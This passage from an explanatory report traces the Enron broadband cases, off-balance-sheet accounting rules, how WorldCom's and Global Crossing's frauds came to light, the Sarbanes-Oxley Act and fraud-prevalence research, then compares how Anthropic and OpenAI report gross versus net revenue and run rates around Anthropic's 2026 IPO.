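The profit let the broadband division report a $60 million loss for 2000, exactly what Enron had told analysts to expect that January. The loss would have been $113 million without Braveheart. Without the original sale to LJM2 as well, it would have been between $167 million and $180 million, depending on which profit figure is right.

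In 2001 the losses became too large for such deals to hide. Broadband lost $494 million in the first three quarters, according to *Enron considers offer for bandwidth business*, a report from the trade site Risk.net. In January, Rice had told analysts the business was worth $36 billion. After Enron went bankrupt that December, one prospective buyer planned an opening bid of $10 million to $50 million.

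### How the criminal cases ended

Prosecutors charged seven broadband executives. Howard and Krautz faced charges over Braveheart. Most of the case against the other five concerned claims that Enron had working software to control its network. The SEC alleged that the software was still in the planning stage when executives presented it to analysts in January 2000. Enron's shares rose from $53 to $72 in the two days after the presentation.

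Rice and Kevin Hannon, the division's president, pleaded guilty in 2004. The other five went on trial in 2005. The jury acquitted Scott Yeager, a strategy executive, on six fraud counts but could not agree on his other charges, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Scott Yeager*. The judge declared a mistrial, and prosecutors split the unresolved charges into three cases.

| Executive | Outcome |
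|---|---|
| Kenneth Rice, chief executive | Guilty plea; 27 months in prison |
| Kevin Hannon, president | Guilty plea; two years in prison |
| Joseph Hirko, former co-chief executive | Mistrial; guilty plea to one count in 2008; 16 months in prison and forfeiture of about $7 million |
| Rex Shelby, head of engineering | Mistrial; two years' probation for insider trading in 2011 |
| Scott Yeager, strategy executive | Acquittal on six fraud counts in 2005 and on the remaining charges in 2009 |
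| Kevin Howard, head of finance | Mistrial; conviction in 2006, overturned in 2007; guilty plea to one count in 2009; a year's probation, nine months of it at home |
| Michael Krautz, accountant | Mistrial; acquittal in 2006 |

Yeager argued before the Supreme Court that the jury, by clearing him of fraud, must have decided that he had no inside information, so prosecutors could not try him again for trading on it. In June 2009 the court ruled, six to three, that the jury's failure to agree on the other counts did not weaken the effect of the acquittals. The trial court acquitted him that October.

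The Braveheart verdicts are harder to interpret. In May 2006 a jury convicted Howard on all five counts and acquitted Krautz of the same charges. The judge overturned Howard's conviction because the jury might have relied on a legal theory that an appeals court had since rejected. That ruling did not settle whether the deal was a sham. Howard then pleaded guilty to one count of falsifying Enron's books and records, but prosecutors won no lasting conviction for the wider conspiracy they alleged.

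CorpWatch's *Split verdict in Enron broadband retrial* reported that Braveheart's investors lost money when Enron collapsed. That gives some support to the argument that their money was at risk. But a lender with a written guarantee would also have lost money when the guarantor went bankrupt, so the loss does not rule out a promise by Enron.

### Who controls the entity and who bears its losses

The Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced the 3 percent test in January 2003 with a rule on "variable interest entities", and revised that rule in December. A variable interest is any stake that gains or loses value with the entity's performance, such as shares, a risky loan or a guarantee.

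An entity falls under the rule if its equity is too small to absorb its expected losses without further support, or if its shareholders lack the usual features of ownership, which are power over the main decisions, exposure to losses and a right to the gains. The 2003 rule presumed that equity below 10 percent of assets was too little unless the company could show otherwise, but equity above 10 percent was not automatically enough.

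Ignoring interest, suppose the $100 million of fibre in the earlier example is equally likely to end up worth $130 million or $70 million. The expected loss is half of $30 million, or $15 million, so $3 million of equity is far too small to absorb it. If the fibre falls to $70 million, the outside investor loses $3 million and the carrier, which has guaranteed the bank loan, loses $27 million. The carrier bears 90 percent of the expected losses, so under the 2003 rule it would have to consolidate the entity.

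Some sponsors got around this calculation too, by paying outside investors to take slightly more than half of the expected losses, as the formula measured them, while the sponsors continued to run the entity. Since 2010, a company has had to consolidate an entity if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results, and also has a right to gains or an exposure to losses that could be significant to the entity. Technology companies now apply this test to entities that build data centres for them.

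The new rule would have made the oral promises to CIBC less useful, though it would not have revealed them. A company that controls an entity and guarantees 97 percent of its funding has to consolidate it whether or not the other 3 percent is at risk. The sale to LJM2 would be harder to judge, because LJM2's $30 million could have absorbed a substantial loss, but Enron controlled the marketing of the fibre and kept most of the gains. Accountants must also consider related parties together, including a company's own officers, so Fastow's role at LJM2 would have counted against treating the buyer as independent.

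## How the frauds were found, and the laws that followed

Arthur Andersen audited WorldCom, Qwest, Global Crossing and Enron, and did not expose the misleading accounts at any of them. WorldCom's internal auditors found its largest false entries. At Global Crossing, a finance executive complained to the company's top lawyer, but the SEC opened its case only after a newspaper reported the complaint. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, before anyone had studied in detail how such frauds are usually found.

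### WorldCom's internal auditors

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's operations and records. At WorldCom they reported in most respects to Sullivan, the finance chief, and until 2002 they generally left auditing the financial statements to Andersen.

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the false entries in late 2001. According to Beresford and colleagues, they received a chart of capital spending that attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate" over nine months, while the group that ran the company's entire network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, asked what projects the headquarters figure covered. Soon afterwards someone removed most of it from the chart, and a footnote in the final audit report listed "line costs" among the items left out. The team did not pursue the matter, and one member said they wanted to avoid being seen as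 digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, moved a follow-up audit to an earlier date. The SEC had sent the company a letter of inquiry in March, Ebbers had resigned as chief executive in April, and KPMG was replacing Andersen. On 29 May Sanjeev Sethi, who tracked capital spending, told Cooper's team that "prepaid capacity" explained part of a gap between two reports. Prepaid capacity came to about $800 million a quarter, and Sethi said he did not understand what it was.

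David Myers, the controller, emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit when WorldCom was spending so little. Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up" first. A delay would have given him time to write off the false assets, as he had planned.

Cooper refused to wait. Gene Morse, one of her managers, got access to the journal entry system and quickly found the entries, which were very large and often round numbers. On 17 June Cooper and Smith asked Betty Vinson, who had made one of the entries, what it was for. Vinson referred Cooper and Smith to her superior, Buford Yates, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. Sullivan then asked Max Bobbitt, head of the board's audit committee, to delay telling the other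 members, but he refused. WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June, 27 days after Cooper's team first heard of prepaid capacity.

Anyone with access to the ledger and a reason to look could have found the entries. Robert Pierson, an operations director, found them in about ten minutes that May while checking a discrepancy in line costs, though he did not know the accounting was improper. Many accounting staff had known about the entries for a year. Most kept quiet because they expected to lose their jobs if they objected, and some saw no point in telling internal auditors who reported to Sullivan.

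### Roy Olofson's letter

Roy Olofson, Global Crossing's vice president for finance, wrote a five-page letter to the company's general counsel in August 2001. The SEC's *Action Memorandum* (2002), in which staff asked for power to subpoena documents, summarizes his complaints. He argued that "cash revenue" and adjusted EBITDA misled investors, that the company recorded some revenue too early, and that some of its reciprocal deals were round trips.

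Global Crossing dismissed Olofson in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. Two days later the Los Angeles Times reported on his letter, and the SEC's staff said that article was the source of their case. The company denied that its accounting was improper. The SEC's 2005 order on the reciprocal deals supported Olofson only in part. His letter would have been useful to investors in August, when they could still have sold their shares.

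### Why Andersen missed the entries

Andersen audited WorldCom by assessing the risks and whether the company's controls addressed them, rather than by checking large numbers of entries against documents. This approach can work if the controls are sound, but WorldCom's accounting staff had made hundreds of huge entries with only a note or an email as support.

Andersen gave WorldCom its highest risk rating, and one partner wrote, "If this job is not maximum, none are." But Andersen never rated the risk of fraud as more than moderate. In June 2001 the audit team met to consider how managers might falsify the accounts. The team identified both improper capitalization of costs and large adjustments made at headquarters. Two months earlier, WorldCom had begun using headquarters adjustments to capitalize costs improperly. The team judged these schemes unlikely and did not change its audit plan.

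Andersen's tests of WorldCom's capital spending started from the forms that authorized construction projects, so they missed the false assets, which had no such forms. Andersen also used software to detect unusual changes from one period to the next, but WorldCom was falsifying its line costs to keep them steady as a share of revenue. Beresford and colleagues argue that steady results in a collapsing industry should have made the auditors suspicious.

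WorldCom also obstructed the audit. Managers repeatedly refused to let Andersen search the computerized general ledger, the master record where Morse and Pierson later found the entries. In late 2001, staff altered a revenue schedule before giving it to Andersen, moving $211 million of headquarters items into regional totals, where they were harder to spot.

Andersen could have reported the refusals to the audit committee but apparently did not. Two documents in Andersen's own files gave different values, $2.7 billion and $5.6 billion, for completed projects transferred between asset accounts over the same nine months, and no one seems to have asked why. In October 2000 WorldCom's British staff told Andersen's British team about the unsupported $33.6 million release in their accounts, but the American team accepted management's explanation.

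Andersen's side of the story is incomplete because its staff would not speak to the board's investigators, who saw only some of its papers. The investigators found no evidence that Andersen knew about the capitalized costs. Melvin Dick, the partner in charge, testified at the July 2002 hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Wrong Numbers* (2002) that WorldCom had never given Andersen the headquarters entries. That was true as far as the investigators could tell, but Andersen had asked for the entries and carried on without them.

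### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder class actions, dropped those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem.

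Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds. The press and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, the SEC 7 percent and shareholders 3 percent. Employees and industry regulators often come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while SEC lawyers have to search for it.

Rewards also seem to matter. Employees exposed 41 percent of cases in health care, where someone who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. Without a reward, employees have much to lose by speaking up. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. In 2010 Congress created similar rewards for tips about securities fraud, worth 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects in larger cases.

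Nearly all these companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the "frauds" may have been negligence or honest mistakes. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that directors or auditors stopped early, so it probably understates their contribution. Deciding who exposed a fraud first also takes judgment. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower.

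### How common fraud is

The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, searched a news database for announcements that companies were restating their accounts. Its *Financial Statement Restatements* (2002) reports 919 announcements by 845 companies between January 1997 and June 2002. The annual number rose from 92 in 1997 to 225 in 2001. Problems with revenue accounted for almost 38 percent of the 919. Share prices fell nearly 10 percent on average, adjusted for market movements, from the day before an announcement to the day after.

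The GAO counted material errors and fraud together, so its figures do not measure fraud alone. They also date each case by when the company corrected its accounts, not when it misstated them. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the SEC's closer attention to accounting in the late 1990s.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. After Enron's fall, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for more scandals.

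Dyck and colleagues estimated how much fraud ordinary scrutiny catches by comparing 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny of those clients exposed all of it. For example, if investigators found fraud at 9 percent of former Andersen clients and 3 percent of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

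| Type of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated share that ordinary scrutiny catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds come to light. This estimate is based on the first two rows because new auditors were most likely to find accounting problems. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 implies that roughly 10 percent were committing fraud, detected or not, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

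The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. The difference between the groups also largely disappeared after 2003, which suggests that it came from the temporary scrutiny. If the scrutiny missed some fraud, the true total is higher than the estimate.

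But the 10 percent estimate depends on the detection rate used. The 33 percent rate comes from accounting problems, while the 3.4 percent figure includes other securities fraud, such as hiding an illegal price-fixing scheme. Using the 47 percent detection rate for class actions lowers the estimate to about 7 percent of companies. The fraud is again mostly alleged, so the 10 percent figure is an estimate of serious suspected misconduct at large companies, not of crimes like WorldCom's.

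### Why fraud rises in booms

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which investors can rely on a company's published report or pay to investigate it. In a simplified example, suppose a good company turns $100 of investment into $130 on average and a bad one turns it into $70. An honest report correctly identifies whether a company is good or bad 70 percent of the time, and an investigation costs $8.

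| Share of companies that are good | Chance of a good company after a positive report | Chance after a negative report | What investors should do | Value of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 56% | 19% | Investigate positive reports, reject the rest | Low, because investors check it |
| 60% | 78% | 39% | Fund positive reports, investigate the rest | High |
| 90% | 95% | 79% | Fund everyone | Low, because nobody needs one |

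When 60 percent of companies are good, an investor who funds one on a positive report has a 22 percent chance of losing $30. The expected loss is about $7, which is less than the $8 cost of an investigation, so investigating is not worthwhile. A bad company can therefore get the money by faking a positive report, whereas with a negative report it would be investigated and get nothing.

Fraud peaks at the end of a boom because investors' beliefs take time to adjust. If investors still think 60 percent of companies are good when the share has fallen to 35 percent, many more bad companies than usual have a reason to lie, and few face an investigation. This can happen even if investors are rational. More disclosure can also increase fraud, because investors check less when they trust published reports more, which makes a false report more valuable. Povel and colleagues conclude that disclosure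 rules reduce fraud reliably only if they make the figures harder to falsify.

Investigators found many large frauds at telecom carriers but few at internet companies, which investors were funding with little scrutiny. AOL, PurchasePro and Homestore were exceptions. In *Corporate fraud and business conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) examined how fraud varied with investor optimism among US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. Fraud became more common as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less common when optimism was extreme. They attribute the pattern partly to weaker monitoring and partly to executives' short-term pay. Because they could observe only detected frauds, they used a statistical model to estimate separately how likely companies were to commit fraud and how likely they were to be caught. The findings may not apply to established companies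 like WorldCom, which may behave differently from newly public ones.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The Act, named after Senator Paul Sarbanes and Representative Michael Oxley, applies mainly to companies that file reports with the SEC. For each annual and quarterly report, the chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and audit committee about any fraud by people with a significant role in financial controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

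Certification makes it harder for a chief executive to claim, as Ebbers did, that other people were responsible for the accounts. But an executive who certifies false accounts without knowing they are false does not commit a crime. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the provision, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

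Managers must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must test them and give an opinion. One basic control requires supporting documents and a second person's approval for large manual entries. WorldCom would have failed a competent test of that control. Senior people can still override controls by colluding, as Sullivan and Myers did.

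The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped the accounting profession from regulating its own audits of public companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect firms and discipline them. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made each company's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor. The committee must give employees a confidential way to raise accounting concerns, which WorldCom's staff lacked. SEC rules under the Act prohibit managers from misleading or coercing an auditor.

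Two other sets of rules address how Enron and Global Crossing presented their results. Since 2003, companies have had to explain off-balance-sheet arrangements that could materially affect their finances. Such a rule would probably have required Enron to describe its support for the entity that bought fibre from LJM2. Regulation G, also from 2003, requires companies to reconcile non-GAAP measures with GAAP figures. In documents filed with the SEC, companies cannot give the non-GAAP figure more prominence than the GAAP one.

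A reconciliation shows what a company has added to its GAAP figures, but not whether the addition makes sense. In 2016 the SEC's staff went further and warned that a measure could be misleading if it counted revenue when customers were billed, when GAAP requires the company to recognize that revenue over time. Global Crossing's "cash revenue" was a very similar measure.

### The contractual obligations table

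In January 2003 the SEC also required most public companies to publish a table of their contractual obligations in the annual report, starting with fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2003. The table had rows for long-term debt, capital leases, operating leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities. Its columns showed how much was due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years, and after five years.

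Purchase obligations were binding agreements to buy goods or services on specified terms, including a fixed or minimum quantity. A five-year take-or-pay contract for computing at $2 billion a year would have appeared as $2 billion in the first column, $4 billion in each of the next two and nothing in the last. Readers could have compared those amounts with the company's cash and revenue without searching the rest of the report.

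The SEC dropped the table requirement in November 2020, and companies could leave the table out from February 2021. The SEC argued that much of the information was already in the financial statements, where readers could easily find it, and that removing the duplication would save companies money. It instead required companies to discuss material cash requirements from known contractual and other obligations, over the next year and beyond. It also replaced the separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements with an instruction to cover them in the general discussion. Some investors had objected to losing the table because it put everything in one place.

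The SEC's argument is strong for debt and leases, because GAAP requires yearly breakdowns of both, but weaker for purchase obligations, because GAAP requires a schedule for only some of them. A company can now describe a large compute commitment in a few sentences without saying how much falls due each year. It must still disclose the commitment if it is material, but investors may find it harder to compare companies. Companies can still publish the table voluntarily.

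### Whether the Act reduced fraud

Restatements became more common after the Act. GAO's *Financial Restatement Database* (2006) reports 1,390 announcements between July 2002 and September 2005, or about 36 a month, compared with 14 a month in the earlier study. Treasury & Risk's *Washington Update* (2006) reported that the share of listed companies restating had risen from 3.7 to 6.8 percent. These figures alone don't show whether accounting was getting worse, because a law that makes companies test their controls should also uncover old mistakes.

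There is better evidence that auditors became more effective at finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 percent before the Enron and WorldCom scandals to 24 percent afterwards, while the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. The Act may not be the only cause, because a new auditing standard on fraud took effect at about the same time and Andersen's collapse had given other firms a strong warning. The study found no evidence that the Act's legal protection for whistleblowers had any effect.

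The share of large companies committing securities fraud that was later detected also fell, from 4.8 percent in 2000–2001 to 2.3 percent in 2004–2005, according to the later study by Dyck and colleagues. But the boom had ended by then, and under Povel and colleagues' theory, fraud would have fallen even without a new law.

The Act's cost is easier to estimate. Dyck and colleagues cite a figure of $19.9 billion a year for compliance. They put the annual cost of fraud at 1.6 percent of the value of US public companies' shares, or $254 billion in 2004. If 10 percent of companies commit fraud, each percentage point accounts for about $25 billion of that cost, so the Act would pay for itself by reducing the rate from 10 to about 9 percent.

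That is a low threshold, but the calculation does not show that the Act met it, and the estimated cost of fraud is uncertain. The requirement to test controls is probably less worthwhile at small companies, because some of the work costs about the same at companies of any size. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's test. For large companies the Act was probably worth its cost, mainly because auditors now look harder for fraud, but no study described here establishes how much fraud it prevented.

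Any effect of these laws may also fade. *Everlasting Fraud* (2024) cites research by Hail, Tahoun and Wang on two centuries of corporate scandals around the world. They found that regulation suppresses fraud for a time, but fraud then returns, often in waves.

### What private companies do not have to do

A private company that does not report to the SEC has no duty under these rules to publish accounts, have its executives certify them or test its controls. It does not have to publicly disclose its purchase obligations or reconcile run-rate revenue with GAAP. Its lenders and investors may require an audit by contract, but the auditor normally follows the accounting profession's standards rather than the PCAOB's, and the results can stay confidential.

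Private companies also sell shares, so the ban on securities fraud applies to them. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving investors to raise more than $700 million. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation covers everyone, and the SEC's rewards for tips extend to tips about private companies.

A company takes on more duties when it files an S-1 to sell shares to the public. The filing must include audited accounts and disclose material obligations, and the auditor must follow PCAOB standards. Once the company is public, its executives must certify its periodic reports. But under rules the SEC adopted in 2006, a new public company does not have to assess its internal controls until its second annual report. In 2012 Congress also exempted new public companies with less than about $1 billion in revenue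 from having an auditor test those controls for up to five years. Investors may buy shares in a fast-growing company more than a year before anyone has to report publicly on whether its accounting controls work.

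## Anthropic and OpenAI: two ways of counting revenue

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has just taken on these duties. It publicly filed an S-1 on 26 October 2026, and on 18 November it priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By the time the offering closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026) for about $93.5 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private and has published no accounts.

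Investors often compare Anthropic and OpenAI by revenue, but the two companies count it differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full amount the customer pays. OpenAI records only its own share of some similar sales. Both companies promote run-rate revenue, a non-GAAP figure that scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue to a full year.

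### Principal or agent

A shop that buys shoes for $60 and sells them for $100 is a principal. It reports revenue gross, recording $100 of revenue and $60 of cost. An estate agent who sells a $500,000 house for a 3 percent commission reports revenue net, recording only the $15,000 commission, because the agent never owned the house.

Internet companies in the late 1990s often fell between the two. Many had no profits, so investors valued them at a multiple of revenue, which gave managers a reason to report as much revenue as possible. Priceline, which sold discounted air tickets and hotel rooms, reported $152 million of revenue for the third quarter of 1999 but owed about $134 million of it to airlines, hotels and other suppliers. A traditional travel agency would have called the $152 million "gross bookings" and reported only its commission as revenue.

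The SEC's chief accountant asked the accounting rule-makers to address the problem in October 1999. That December, the SEC's staff published an example in Staff Accounting Bulletin 101. A website takes a $175 order for another company's product and keeps $25. The other company ships the product and handles returns. The staff concluded that the website should report revenue of $25.

In 2000 a task force of the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued EITF 99-19, a fuller list of signs. Responsibility to the customer, the risk of unsold stock and freedom to set the price all pointed to gross reporting, while earning a fixed fee or percentage pointed to net reporting. The list left room for judgment, and Priceline continued to report its main sales gross, partly because it chose the supplier and had some control over the price.

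Under the current standard, ASC 606, which public companies began adopting in 2018, a seller is a principal if it controls the product or service before the customer receives it. Responsibility, stock risk and pricing are still evidence of control. This test works well for shoes but less well for AI, because a model produces each answer on demand, so nobody holds a stock of answers. A developer that has promised to pay for computing capacity runs a similar risk, but accountants have to rely mainly on who is responsible to the customer and who sets the price.

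### A $100 sale through a cloud provider

Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a developer's model. The provider keeps $20 and passes on $80, and the developer spends $50 on computing. If the developer reports the gross amount of $100 as revenue, it also has to decide whether to classify the provider's $20 as a cost of delivering the service or as a selling expense.

| Developer's accounts, $ | Gross, with the $20 as a delivery cost | Gross, with the $20 as a selling expense | Net |
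|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of delivering the service | −70 | −50 | −50 |
| Gross profit | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Selling expense | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Operating profit | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gross margin | 30% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Operating margin | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |

Profit and cash are the same in all three columns, so gross reporting cannot turn a loss into a profit the way WorldCom's entries did. It makes the company look a quarter larger and lowers its operating margin. It can raise or lower gross margin, which investors often use to compare software companies. Two developers with identical businesses could report gross margins of 50 percent and 37.5 percent.

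### How each company applies the test

Anthropic considers itself the principal in every such sale and records the cloud provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. OpenAI records only its share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, and considers net revenue more accurate. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice between the two methods depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

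The best argument for Anthropic's method is that the customer has chosen Claude, and only Anthropic can build, update or repair it. On this view, the cloud provider is a sales channel, and investors should see its cut listed as a distribution expense. The best argument for OpenAI's method is that Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as part of its own cloud service, signs the contracts and sends the bills. OpenAI never receives the share of customers' payments that Microsoft keeps.

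But Amazon also bills its own cloud customers for Claude, so the two arrangements look very similar from outside. The differences that matter for accounting are in contracts that outsiders mostly cannot read. Either method is lawful if it fits the contracts, and there is no public evidence that either company chose its method to deceive investors.

The SEC let Anthropic's registration take effect on 18 November, but the cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

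The choice makes only a modest difference to Anthropic. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. Net reporting would also raise costs as a share of revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If the same 6 to 10 percent reduction applied to that period, these costs would be about 58 to 61 percent of net revenue.

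### Why a run rate exceeds the year's revenue

Suppose a company's revenue is $100 million in January and grows by 10 percent a month. Its revenue is $285 million in December and $2.14 billion for the whole year. Its run rate at the end of December is 12 times $285 million, or $3.42 billion, which is 60 percent more than its revenue for the year.

Both figures are correct. The run rate of $3.42 billion is what the company would earn in the next year if every month matched December. It would earn $6.7 billion if growth continued at 10 percent a month, and less than $3.42 billion if customers left.

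Run rates are most reliable for subscriptions. A customer with a yearly contract at $1,000 a month will almost certainly pay $12,000. Businesses that build products on AI models usually pay for the amount of text the model processes, so their bills can fall as soon as they use less or switch to a cheaper model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has committed to large payments for computing. *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's contracted sales depend partly on usage, which affects when the company can recognize the revenue.

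The choice of month also matters when a company multiplies one month's revenue by 12. If daily use is constant, a 31-day month brings in 11 percent more than a 28-day February. One customer's large project, a holiday or a price cut can distort the figure, and a company can choose to announce the figure after a good month. Since 2020, the SEC has asked public companies in its guidance to define such measures and explain how they calculate them.

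### Anthropic's run rates and its accounts

Anthropic published run rates for well over a year before it published accounts. Its stated run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives $4 billion for July 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives about $9 billion for the end of that year. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a run rate of $65 billion as of the end of July, according to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

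The October S-1 gave full accounts only to the end of June. Anthropic reported its third-quarter revenue as a ratio, 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024, which *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) converted to about $16.9 billion. Some commentators thought Anthropic was hiding a weak quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare full quarterly accounts to S-1 standard, and predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. That amendment, filed on 2 November, included them and gave the quarter's revenue as $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier.

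The table compares the run rates with revenue from the accounts. The 2025 figure is from the prospectus, as reported by 鲍. The second-quarter figure is calculated from Mowshowitz's statement that revenue grew 45 percent, to $16.8 billion, in the third quarter.

| Announced run rate | Revenue for the period around it | The same revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| About $9 billion, end of 2025 | $4.6 billion, full year 2025 | $4.6 billion |
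| $47 billion, May 2026 | About $11.6 billion, second quarter of 2026 | About $46 billion |
| $65 billion, end of July 2026 | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion |

The first run rate is almost twice the year's revenue because Anthropic was growing fast. The other two are close to the quarterly results, which is good evidence that Anthropic calculated them fairly. The quarterly figures in an S-1 are usually unaudited, so the revenue in the 2026 comparisons is less certain than in the 2025 one.

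The July figure was accurate but could still have misled anyone who expected the earlier growth to continue. If it was July's revenue multiplied by 12, Anthropic took in about $5.4 billion that month. That leaves $11.6 billion for August and September, or $5.8 billion a month, an annual rate of about $70 billion. The run rate had risen by 38 percent between May and the end of July, but average monthly revenue in August and September was only about 7 percent above July's.

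A run rate also doesn't measure costs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss. The loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributed the change to short-term purchases of computing capacity.

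Before the amendment, Bloomberg had reported an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the same quarter, as Mowshowitz noted. The GAAP margin was about minus 3 percent. Adjusted margins commonly exclude stock-based pay, so an investor would need Anthropic's reconciliation of the two figures to know how much of the difference to ignore.

### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public without OpenAI filing them. The writer Ed Zitron obtained the audited statements and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

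Its net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion. Most of the extra $40 billion or so came from revaluing securities that investors could convert into shares. When a company's value rises, it may have to record a larger obligation to the holders of such securities, and the increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic reported large losses of the same kind, so net loss is a poor guide to how either business is performing.

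Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion during 2025. That is about one and a half times the year's reported revenue, roughly the ratio in the earlier example of 10 percent monthly growth, so the two figures are compatible. This is a weaker check than the one on Anthropic because OpenAI has filed no quarterly results and has not made its revenue policy public.

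### The fall in AI shares on 8 October 2026

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors in a presentation that its annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), investors had produced the higher figure by adding sales through cloud partners, to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

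Other accounts differ on where the higher figure came from. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (Irish Times, 2026) attributes the $70 billion to OpenAI itself. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an unnamed source who puts the figure at $68 billion and agrees that it included partners' gross revenue. OpenAI declined to comment, 鲍 reported. If OpenAI did supply the figure, it matters a great deal whether the company told investors how it was calculated.

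Shares had opened lower and fell faster after the report. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, lost 8 percent, Oracle 5.5 percent, Intel 5.3 percent and Nvidia 2.9 percent, according to Wheatley. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25 percent, its worst day since mid-August. 鲍 reported a 13 percent fall at Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for data centres.

None of these suppliers had announced a change in its business. Cape Fear Advisors searched seven suppliers' filings for 8 and 9 October and found no mention of OpenAI. The same investor presentation also contained good news for suppliers, which was that OpenAI's run rate had grown 77 percent during the third quarter and its run rate from business customers had grown 107 percent.

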